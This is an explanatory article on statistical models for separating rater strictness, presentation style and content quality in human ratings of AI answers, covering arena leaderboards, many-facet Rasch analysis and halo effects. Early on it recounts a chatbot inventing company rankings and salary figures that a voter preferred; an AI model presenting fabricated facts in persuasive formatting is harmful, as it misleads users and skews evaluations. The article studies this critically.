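# Separating rater severity, style and quality in human preference judgments of AI outputs

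## What a preference judgment measures

People who build language models often ask humans to judge which model answers open-ended questions better. A rater reads one or more responses, each a model's answer to one prompt, and gives a verdict by scoring or comparing them. Public chatbot rankings and the training of new models both rely on large collections of these verdicts. A verdict depends on the quality of the content, how the response looks, how strict the rater is, and chance. Two families of statistical models are meant to separate these influences. One comes from educational testing, where examiners mark the same essays with unequal strictness. The other was developed for chatbot leaderboards, whose operators suspected that people were voting for answers because of their length and formatting.

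Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena) is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. One user asked for the top five companies to work for. One response, in plain prose, named companies that do top the published lists and warned that the rankings change from year to year. The other, a long bulleted list, claimed that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple ranked first to fifth on the Fortune, Glassdoor and LinkedIn lists, and added salary figures. The model had made up the rankings, but the user voted for its response. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, chose this example while launching a leaderboard to compete with Arena's, so it doesn't show how often such votes occur.

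Perhaps the user believed the rankings and judged the second answer more informative. Checking them would have meant looking up three lists. In another vote that Surge AI describes, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer got the difference right, and a little arithmetic would have been enough to check. Or perhaps the facts played no part and the user likes bullet points, as many people may, or likes them more than other people do. The user could also have taken the bullets as a sign of effort and thought better of the content because of them. A user with high standards might have thought poorly of both answers and still picked one. The choice may also have been careless, as some are.

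A single vote fits every one of these accounts. Telling them apart takes many votes and a model of how the influences combine.

### Graded scores and pairwise choices

Human judgments of model outputs come in two main forms. In the first, graded scoring, a rater gives each response a number on a fixed scale, often for several criteria. This is common in annotation projects, where a developer recruits raters and gives them written guidelines. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used about 1,000 annotators. A graded score applies to one response on its own, so a 1 for correctness is a bad mark regardless of how other responses scored.

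With pairwise choices, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Public arenas work this way because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena*, "it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric" with feedback from so many different users. On their site, a user types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side, and may continue the conversation before voting. The user can pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers, and sees the models' names only after voting. Voting is voluntary. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, pooled about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena's releases for parts of 2024 and 2025. The left-hand response won 34% of them and the right-hand one 35%, with 17% ties and 15% rejections of both.

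Schools used paired comparisons before AI evaluation did. In comparative judgement, a method for assessing work such as pupils' writing, judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, trace the method to the idea that people are better at comparing things than at placing them on an absolute scale. However, a choice alone doesn't show how good either answer is, and the better one may still be useless. Some designs recover part of the lost detail by asking how large the difference is, with options from "A much better" to "B much better".

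The third big use of these data is training reward models, which score new responses so that developers can use the scores to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts from pairs in which a human chose one response and rejected the other. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the chosen response the higher score. Developers can also train reward models on graded scores, which is the purpose of *HelpSteer2*.

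Preference judgments do not directly measure whether an answer is right. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, states that arena rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability.

### The logit scale and the Bradley–Terry model

Unlike its length, the quality of a response cannot be observed directly. Psychometricians call such a property latent. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes an observation in this kind of measurement as the joint product of the object under study, the question asked about it, and the rater who answers. The analyst sees only the ratings or votes, and infers the latent property from them using a model of how it affects their probabilities.

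Such a model is awkward to build from probabilities because they stop at 0 and 1. If good formatting added ten percentage points to a response's chance of winning, a response that already won 95% of the time would end up at 105%. Odds have no upper limit. They are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 (three to one). The natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, has no lower limit either. It is zero for an even chance, positive for a higher chance and negative for a lower one. Effects can be added on this scale without producing an impossible probability.

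| Difference in logits | Odds of winning | Probability of winning | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 521 |

The last column follows Zilinskas and colleagues in using the chess-rating convention, in which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. The same step in logits changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. Half a logit raises a 50% chance of winning to 62%, but raises an 88% chance only to 92%.

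The Bradley–Terry model applies this scale to pairwise choices. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference of their strengths. Writing *a* and *b* for the strengths of A and B:

log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b*

or, in terms of probability,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Suppose A is 0.5 logits stronger than B. Then e^−0.5 is about 0.61, and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that A wins 62% of their contests. Fitting the model reverses this calculation. If A won 62 of 100 votes against B and there were no other competitors, the estimated gap would be the logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49. With a hundred competitors, a computer looks for the strengths that make all the observed votes most probable.

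Arenas and reward-model training use the same formula. In an arena, the competitors are language models, each with one strength that covers all its responses. In reward-model training, the competitors are individual responses, and the reward model computes each response's strength from its text and the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that differences in strength add up. If A is half a logit stronger than B, and B half a logit stronger than C, then A must be a full logit stronger than C and beat it 73% of the time. The model therefore can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The same assumption lets it place two competitors on one scale even if no one compared them directly.

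Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the Bradley–Terry model to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is closely related to the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the log-odds that a candidate passes a test equal the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. Replacing the test's difficulty with an opponent's strength gives the Bradley–Terry model.

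### The parts of an impression

The influences on the vote about employers can now go into one line. A rater's impression of a response, in logits, is

impression = quality + style appeal − severity + noise

Quality here means the worth of a response's content. Its exact meaning depends on the study, which might measure correctness alone or correctness and completeness together. Style appeal is how much a response's style features raise or lower a rater's impression of it. These features are measurable properties of presentation, such as length, headers, bold text, lists and emoji. Part of their appeal is common to raters, and the rest is taste, the amount by which one rater's liking for a feature differs from the average. Severity is a rater's tendency to score the same responses lower than other raters do. It has a minus sign because it lowers the rater's impression of every response.

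Noise is everything else that varies from one occasion to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, gives a rough sense of its size. Ten raters judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. When they had first called a response "much better", they favoured it again 73.9% of the time. When they had first called it "slightly better", they favoured it again 58.6% of the time. Ten raters is a small sample, but the responses were the same both times, so the reversals must have come from the raters.

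In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the response that makes the better impression. Suppose the plain answer about employers has a quality of 1.0 and no style appeal, while the bulleted answer has a quality of 0.3 and a style appeal of 1.2. For a rater with a severity of 0.4, the impressions before noise are 0.6 and 1.1. The bulleted answer leads by 0.5 logits, so it wins 62% of the time despite its worse content. Severity lowers both impressions equally and so doesn't affect the gap. A graded score rates a single response, so severity affects it directly. The many-facet Rasch model, the main tool for such data, therefore has a separate term for severity.

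The step from impressions to the Bradley–Terry formula depends on how the noise is distributed. Fradkin and colleagues model human votes on Arena in much the form used here. A user's utility from a response is the sum of terms for its accuracy (scored by a judge model, a language model acting as the rater), its style, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen, plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent and follow a type-I extreme value distribution, the probability that a user who does not reject both responses picks A over B is exactly the logistic formula above, applied to the difference between the two responses' utilities without the shocks.

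### Which terms the data can determine

The parts of a sum cannot always be recovered from the data. A quantity is identified if the data, given the model's assumptions, can determine it. One way to check is to change the quantity, adjust the other terms to compensate, and see whether the model's predictions stay the same. If they do, the quantity is not identified, and more of the same data will not help. A wide margin of error is a different problem, because it shrinks as more votes come in.

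The simplest case is the Bradley–Terry model itself. Adding 10 to every strength leaves the differences and the predicted votes unchanged, so only the differences are identified. Analysts set the overall level by convention: Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, and Zilinskas and colleagues centre the strengths so that the average rating is 1,000. Lambert notes that reward model scores can be shifted in the same way. On such a leaderboard, a model rated 1,087 has an implied 62% chance of beating one rated 1,000, but the ratings don't show whether either model is good.

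The unit of the scale has a similar problem. If all the raters became twice as erratic, a gap of 1 logit would shrink to 0.5, and the stronger response would win 62% of the time instead of 73%. Steady raters judging two responses closer in quality would produce the same 62%. The usual fix is to hold the spread of the noise at a standard value, so a gap in logits is always measured relative to the noise.

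Other ambiguities arise when a model multiplies two unknown quantities. Fradkin and colleagues let users differ in how much they care about accuracy, and multiply each user's weight by a loss that grows as the accuracy score falls. Doubling all the weights and halving all the losses would change nothing observable, so they fix the average weight at one. The way data are collected can also limit what a model can estimate. Users might be readier to reject both answers to some prompts than to others, but the study could not estimate a separate threshold for each prompt because each Arena prompt gets only one vote.

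Quality and style appeal are the hardest to separate, and no convention settles how to do it. The bulleted answer in the worked example led by 0.5 logits because its style outweighed its content. It would have the same lead, and win exactly as often, if its content were half a logit better and style counted for nothing. An analyst can't tell these explanations apart from the votes on that pair alone. Doing so takes either a separate measure of quality or a set of responses in which style and quality vary independently. Wu and Aji (2023) built such a set for *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or about 50 words, either correctly or with planted faults, and checked and edited the results by hand. A planted error could be as small as an invented name, as in an answer about coping with stress that recommends meditation under "a professional like John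 Zen". Arena's users write their own prompts and nobody plants faults in the models' answers, so the votes there come with no record of which answers are faulty.

A model's estimated strength includes any lasting appeal that the analysis does not account for separately. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, imagine a model A that is accurate but terse, and a model B that is weaker on substance but writes long, detailed, well-formatted answers. A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives each model one number, so the votes B wins by its formatting raise its strength. Adding a term for length can move some of that advantage into the new term, but the rest stays in B's strength. This remains true however many terms the analyst adds. Fradkin and colleagues include terms for accuracy and thirteen response features, and their number for each model still includes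 any lasting difference in appeal that those terms do not explain. Zilinskas and colleagues likewise call the strength in their adjusted ranking a remaining preference and warn against reading it as "pure skill". If users like a model for its sense of humour and no one has measured humour, the votes it wins that way count towards its strength.

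## Estimating rater severity from graded scores

A low score can come from a poor response or a strict rater. In a large annotation project, no rater scores every response, so some responses happen to get stricter raters than others, which lowers their average raw scores. Examination boards usually correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989.

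### The many-facet Rasch model

A facet is anything that shifts scores systematically. For language-model outputs there are usually three: the response, the criterion and the rater. The model combines them with the steps of the rating scale, and gives the log-odds that a response receives score *k* and not the score just below it:

log-odds of *k* over *k* − 1 = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τₖ*

- *θ* (theta) is the quality of the response.
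- *δ* (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may hand out high marks for fluency more readily than for completeness.
- *ρ* (rho) is the severity of the rater. It is positive for strict raters and negative for lenient ones.
- *τₖ* (tau) is the threshold of score *k*, which measures how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 to *k*.

Quality, severity, the criterion and the threshold are all in logits. If the criterion and threshold are zero, a response of quality 1.0 scored by a lenient rater with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1.0 − (−1) = 2, or an 88% chance of the higher score. A better response, of quality 1.5, scored by a rater with a severity of +1 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance. The worse response is therefore more likely to get the higher score. If a rater of severity zero had scored both, the chances would have been 73% for the worse response and 82% for the better one.

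On a scale with more than two scores, the formula applies to each pair of adjacent scores. For example, a scale might have the scores 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds at −1 and +1. If a response has quality 1.0 and the rater has severity zero, the log-odds are 2 for a score of 1 over a score of 0, and 0 for a score of 2 over a score of 1. A score of 1 is therefore 7.4 times as likely as a score of 0 and as likely as a score of 2. Scaling the three probabilities to add up to 100% gives the middle row of this table.

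| Rater's severity | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 1.71 |
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.41 |
| +1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

The first logit of extra severity lowers this response's score by 0.30 points and the second lowers it by another 0.41, because a lenient rater's scores are already bunched near the top of the scale. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each lenient rater's scores would therefore be only a rough correction.

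A computer fits the model by finding the estimates at which the expected total score for each response, rater and criterion equals the actual total. Linacre explains this principle in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, which he wrote for users of his program Facets. If every rater scores every response on every criterion, the quality estimates rank the responses exactly as the raw totals do. Correcting for severity can change the order only when responses have had different raters.

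### Overlap between raters

Severity is relative to other raters, so raters need to score some of the same responses. Suppose Anna and Ben each mark the same 100 responses, all equally good, as acceptable or unacceptable. Anna accepts 73 and Ben accepts 50. Anna's log-odds of accepting a response are about 1 and Ben's are 0, so Ben is about one logit more severe. If Ben and Clara share another batch, and Clara is one logit more severe than Ben, she must be about two logits more severe than Anna, even though she and Anna have never scored the same response.

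Some studies build such chains on purpose. For *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. A study can also link raters by giving them all a few of the same items. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* describes a trial in which all the raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal workload.

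The overlap between raters need not be large. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, cite a simulation in which severe raters were reliably identified even when only 5% of the performances had two raters. But Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that having fewer shared performances affected the estimates for raters more than those for examinees and tasks, which held up well.

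The method can't separate severity from quality when two groups of raters score no responses in common. Suppose Anna and Ben score only the responses of one language model, Clara and Dev score only those of another, and the second model gets lower scores. This could mean that its responses are worse or that Clara and Dev are stricter. Adding one logit to the quality of every response in the second group and one logit to the severity of both its raters leaves every predicted score unchanged. Comparisons within each group are still sound, but the scores can't be used to compare the two models, which was the project's aim. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, another help page for Facets, warns that in this situation the program prints one of infinitely many equally good solutions.

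Raters can split into separate groups by accident. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, describes examinations in which raters are supposed to change partners at every session but quietly keep the same one. Even a large network may be connected only when all its data are included. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* covers 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors in the UK, and all the examiners in the full data were connected. When the researchers used just two sittings of the examination, one pair was still connected, but another split into 19 groups.

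Where links between raters are missing, random assignment can substitute for them. If responses are assigned at random, each rater's share should be about equally good on average, so a rater who gives low grades on average is probably severe. Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, accepts this as a basis for computing severity without any overlap. However, the shares will still differ somewhat by chance. If quality has a standard deviation of one logit and two raters get 50 responses each, the average quality of their responses will typically differ by about 0.2 logits, and the analysis will count that gap as severity. Linacre concedes that such an assumption favours some examinees over others, and quotes two colleagues who call it "the luck of the draw".

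The assumption also has to match what the project randomised. In the example with Clara and Dev, an analyst could force the two groups of responses to have the same average quality. The program would run without an error, even though this constraint assumes that the two language models are equally good.

### Centrality, consistency and drift

The formula above uses the same thresholds for all raters. Because raters use scales differently, a common extension gives each rater a separate set. In the three-point example, a rater of severity zero gave the response the middle score 47% of the time. If that rater's thresholds were −2 and +2 instead of −1 and +1, the figure would be 71%. The rater is no stricter than before, but a response now has to be very bad or very good to score outside the middle. This pattern is called centrality, and it corresponds to widely spaced thresholds. Jin and Eckes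 therefore recommend the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as one index. A large value suggests centrality, and a small one suggests that the rater tends to use the extremes.

Central raters are easier to detect than to correct for. Jin and Eckes argue that the usual models, which have a parameter for severity but none for centrality, do not correct the quality estimates for centrality. They prefer a model that multiplies a shared set of thresholds by a weight for each rater. In an earlier study, they found that adding this weight moved examinees an average of about five places in the ranking for a writing test and about three for a speaking test.

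The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lists this among the model's strong assumptions. Analysts check it with fit statistics. For each score, they take the difference between the actual and expected score, divide it by the standard deviation the model predicts, and square the result. A rater's infit is a weighted average of these squares, with more weight on the scores that carry more information. Outfit is the plain average, so it reacts more to a few scores far from what the model predicts. A value of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts. Higher values suggest erratic scoring, and lower values suggest scores that are too predictable. A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5.

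Analysts have often taken a low infit as a sign of centrality, since a rater who keeps to the middle looks predictable. Simulations by Jin and Eckes show that this inference can be badly wrong. When the criteria differ widely in difficulty, the model predicts that a rater's scores will vary accordingly. A rater who gives middling scores throughout doesn't fit that prediction, and in one such simulation had an infit of about 1.5, while a rater who favoured the extremes averaged below 1. Halo effects, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria, can also distort infit.

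High agreement between raters can also mislead. Some examination boards send any disagreement of more than one point to a third rater and drop raters who disagree too often. Linacre argues that raters then learn to avoid the ends of the scale when in doubt. Their scores agree more, the thresholds spread out and the reported reliability goes up, but the scores contain less information about the performances. An annotation project that pays or dismisses raters according to their agreement with others gives them the same reason to avoid extreme scores.

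Severity can also drift over time, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, reminds test designers to monitor it. A direct check is to estimate a separate severity for each rater in each week. The weeks need to be linked, just as raters do, for instance by repeating a few benchmark responses. Otherwise, a rater who seems to have become stricter may simply have been given worse responses. Mignemi and colleagues also model the sequence of ratings. In their model, a score can depend on the quality of the previous response the rater judged, and a rater's ability to tell good from bad can improve with practice or decline with fatigue.

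### Nineteen systems for writing summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied these methods to ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems. Seventeen were language models in various versions and settings, one was a set of human-written reference summaries, and one copied the first three sentences of the article. The data contain 6,312 ratings and cover 639 articles.

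The researchers measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones. Kappa was .50 for accuracy, .48 for coverage, .47 for overall quality and .31 for coherence. These values are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but chance would have produced much of that agreement because 7s were so common.

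Most raters' severities were close to zero. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe ones, Rater 10, also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems, a sign of centrality. (The paper at one point describes central raters as having compressed thresholds, but its analysis uses the opposite reading, which is the one that Jin and Eckes justify.)

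Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems in three ways: by raw mean scores, by a Rasch-type model with no term for raters, and by the many-facet model with separate thresholds for each rater. The table leaves out the human-written summaries and the copied sentences.

| System | Raw means | Model without raters | Many-facet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on news summaries | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
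| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on news summaries | 2nd | 3rd or lower | 4th |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback | 3rd | 2nd | 1st or 2nd |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback | 4th or lower | 3rd or lower | 1st or 2nd |

Under the many-facet model, the two systems trained with human feedback also overtook the human-written summaries. Models with no training in summarisation stayed near the bottom throughout. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because some systems had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or favoured the middle of the scale. They point out that the larger feedback model's raters, who included Rater 10, scored it severely.

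This may be right, but the analysis leaves several gaps. Many of the summaries had only one rater, so each one's quality estimate is its scores plus a correction based on how that rater scored other summaries. If Rater 10 disliked one particular article, there are no other raters' scores to compare against. Also, if a summary's only rater gave it four 7s, those scores alone don't yield a finite quality estimate, because any increase in quality makes them more likely. The estimate then depends on a convention or an added assumption.

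A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the model to each system separately, after failing to estimate a version with the system as an extra facet. The likely cause is that each summary belongs to one system, so raising a system by a logit and lowering all of its summaries by a logit leaves the predictions unchanged. Winsteps describes the same problem with a student's ability and gender. A simple solution is to drop the system term, fit all the summaries together, and average the estimates for each system afterwards. A joint fit is feasible. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a study mainly about judge models, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight human raters' scores for 1,600 summaries from 16 systems.

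Separate fits don't automatically share a scale, because each needs its own zero. Suppose two systems write summaries of equal quality, 1.0, but raters of severity 0 score the first system and raters of severity 1 score the second. A joint fit could estimate the difference in severity from other summaries that link the two groups of raters. A separate fit to the second system includes only the strict raters. If it follows the common convention of setting their average severity to zero, the estimated quality of the summaries also drops to 0. The second system then appears one logit worse than the first, which is the error the method is supposed to remove.

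The scales would line up if the same raters took part in every fit and were equally severe each time. In this study, raters scored different numbers of systems, and a rater's estimated severity varied from one system to another, though some of that variation is probably noise from small samples. Other researchers align separate scales explicitly. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, relies on raters and tasks shared by the data sets. Before comparing a scale based on human ratings of hate speech with one based on ratings by language models, Sachdeva and Boudol shifted one of them until a chosen survey question was equally difficult on both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no such step, so some of the reshuffling could come from where each fit set its zero.

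It is also unclear how much the raw means needed correcting. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated. If all of them had done so, the same raters would have scored every system on the same articles, and the raw means would have been a fair comparison. But 6,312 ratings for 639 articles is only about ten per article, which suggests that the coverage was less complete.

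Finally, no outside evidence supports the new order. Researchers could test it by counting the factual errors in each system's summaries, or by collecting new scores from a panel in which everyone rates the same summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept. Their analysis is a good reason to look more closely at Rater 10, but it does not establish whether the two feedback models wrote the best summaries.

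### Safety ratings of a chatbot

Linkage is not a problem in the second case, because every rater judged every conversation. The data come from DICES, a public data set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The part used here has 350 conversations and 123 raters. Niu, Bradley and colleagues drew five of these raters and 100 conversations at random for *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (2025). They analysed the answers to six questions, on harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, breaches of policy and overall safety. Each answer was scored 0 for no, 1 for unsure or 2 for yes.

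The five severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66, a range of 2.49 logits, which multiplies the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers by 12. Where the rater at one end had a 10% chance of giving the higher answer, the rater at the other end had a 57% chance. High scores here mean harm, so the most severe rater was, confusingly, the one who found almost nothing wrong with the chatbot. Sachdeva and Boudol use the term in the same way for hate speech, where a severe rater has a high bar for calling a comment hateful.

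All five raters were reasonably consistent by their own standards, with infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, but pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Niu and colleagues think the model has an advantage over ordinary agreement statistics because it can distinguish a rater with a different standard from a careless one. They also doubt that the differences are errors, since DICES used raters of different genders and ethnic backgrounds precisely to record different views of what counts as harm. Removing severity gives the view of an average member of this panel, and five other people might have a different average.

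Because every rater judged every conversation, adjusting for severity could not have changed the order of the conversations by total score. The analysis is more useful as a check on the questionnaire. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer at any level of harm, which happens when the threshold for "yes" is no higher than the one for "unsure", so the three-point scale was in effect a yes-or-no question. The six questions also didn't seem to measure a single thing. The panel's agreement was .615 on political affiliation and .025 on breaches of policy, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because agreement varied so much between questions, a single severity for each rater is a crude description. The study used only five of 123 raters, so it is best read as a demonstration of the method, and the spread of severity in the full group may well be different.

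### Style appeal that raters share

Even with ample overlap, well-behaved thresholds and steady raters, *θ* includes both the quality of the content and any style appeal that all raters share, as a model's strength does in a Bradley–Terry fit. If everyone likes bullet points equally, the bulleted answer about employers still comes out half a logit ahead of the plain one, despite its worse content. Rater agreement and fit statistics would not reveal this preference, because all the raters share it.

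Individual taste is a little easier to detect. A rater who dislikes bullet points will score bulleted responses lower than the model predicts and plain ones higher, which raises that rater's infit. But if nearly all the responses in a project have bullet points, the same rater will score lower than everyone else, and the model will estimate that the rater is severe.

Instructions to raters can allow style to affect scores. In the data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used, the guidelines for overall quality allowed raters to consider any other aspects they felt were important. If the raters shared a preference for a certain length or tone, the quality estimates included that preference.

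## Scoring style and substance separately

If style affects scores for overall quality, one remedy is to ask raters for separate scores on accuracy, completeness, clarity and presentation. A rater could then give the bulleted answer about employers top marks for presentation and a 1 for accuracy, and the developer could decide how much each should count. *HelpSteer* uses a scheme like this.

Scoring style and substance separately works only if raters can judge one without being swayed by the other. To score the bulleted answer's accuracy, the user would have had to look up the three lists or guess, and a guess could be too generous because a neat list with salary figures looks well researched.

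### How style gets into accuracy scores

Style can raise an accuracy score through the halo effect. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three ways this can happen. The rater may form a general impression and score every criterion by it. A single striking feature, such as legible handwriting, may dominate the rater's view. Or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ, perhaps because of fatigue.

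Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that crowdworkers let an answer's irrelevance affect their ratings of some of its other qualities. The researchers sometimes paired a prompt with a model's answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though their instructions said explicitly that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality. Ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't suffer in the same way, perhaps because a rater can check those at a glance.

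In the main experiment, the three researchers varied the models' tone by giving them hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
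|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in the opposite order to the researchers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but a bias would have to be very large to produce the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

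Wu and Aji tested separate scoring on answers with planted errors, asking first for a single verdict on each pair of answers and then for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. With a single verdict, crowdworkers rated 100-word answers containing several major errors at 1,025 points, above correct 50-word answers at 970. (One major error was the advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day.) Asking about accuracy separately barely helped. Correct long answers scored 1,056 for accuracy, correct short ones 963, and short ones with several major errors 955. Being 50 words shorter therefore lowered a correct answer's accuracy score by 93 points, while several major errors lowered a short answer's score by only 8 more.

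Wu and Aji also recruited a more careful group of 20 raters, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were much better at spotting errors, but still rated correct short answers lower for accuracy (1,040) than long answers with one minor error (1,090). Their language ratings fell from 1,109 for correct long answers to 1,010 for long answers with major factual errors, although neither kind of answer contained planted language mistakes. Halo may therefore also lead raters to mark down presentation when the substance is wrong. But this group judged only 200 pairs in the single-verdict round, compared with 5,280 for the crowd, and with samples that small, a difference of 50 or even 100 points could be chance.

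Separate questions did help GPT-4 as a judge model. When asked for a single verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors above correct short ones, by 1,206 to 1,096. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the correct short answers higher, by 1,158 to 993. A separate question helps a judge that can tell which answer is wrong, but crowdworkers who don't check the facts have little to go on except their overall impression.

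The models in both experiments are long out of date, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but there is less reason to think that the raters have changed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed a larger set of human ratings, though these too date from late 2023. In that dataset, 1,396 people rated responses from 21 models, then scored their favourite in each conversation on seven attributes. They tended to see longer responses as more factual, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. The associations were weak, with scores changing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the feature. They also may not be halo effects, because the attribute's full wording was "factual and informative", and a longer response may well be more informative.

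Asking for separate scores can also change the overall score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from people who had just checked for specific errors and from people who had not. The ratings from people who had checked followed the errors more closely. If a project adds criteria to its form, its new overall scores may therefore not be comparable with its old ones.

### Why correlated scores are ambiguous

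When Chen and colleagues averaged the attribute scores for each model, the seven attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92. Raters may have introduced some of this overlap, but some models may also really be better than others at nearly everything. Psychologists call the first "illusory halo" and the second "true halo". Averaging over many raters also removes noise that would otherwise lower the correlations.

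The correlation between accuracy and clarity scores doesn't by itself show whether accurate responses tend to be clear or raters' overall impressions affect both scores. In one hypothetical project, accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and raters report both faithfully. In another, accuracy and clarity are unrelated and each has a variance of only 0.2, but raters add their overall impression to both scores. That impression has a variance of 0.8 and is unrelated to either quality, so each score again has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. If everything follows a normal distribution, the data from the two projects will look identical however many responses the raters score. Yet in the second project, only a fifth of the variation in accuracy scores comes from accuracy.

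Using different raters for different criteria solves part of the problem. If Anna scores only accuracy and Ben scores only clarity, Anna's impression of a response can't raise its clarity score. Eckes and Jin cite evidence that this design reduces illusory halo, but it costs more and doesn't correct for impressions that raters share. If bullet points impress both Anna and Ben, both scores will still rise.

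*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay marking, found that a similar design worked for judge models. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between criterion scores that remained after a many-facet Rasch model had accounted for essay quality and severity. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median correlation across six judge models, from .31 to .16. However, the measure also depends on which raters the Rasch model includes. For the same human raters, it ranged from .00 to .26 when the model was fitted to humans alone, and from .36 to .59 when judge models were included. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

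Eckes and Jin tried a statistical solution that works with ordinary rating designs. It relies on some criteria being harder than others. If completeness is one logit harder than fluency, a normal rater will usually give lower scores for completeness. In their model, a halo rater ignores this difference and uses one difficulty and one set of thresholds for every criterion. The model estimates the probability that each rater is a halo rater.

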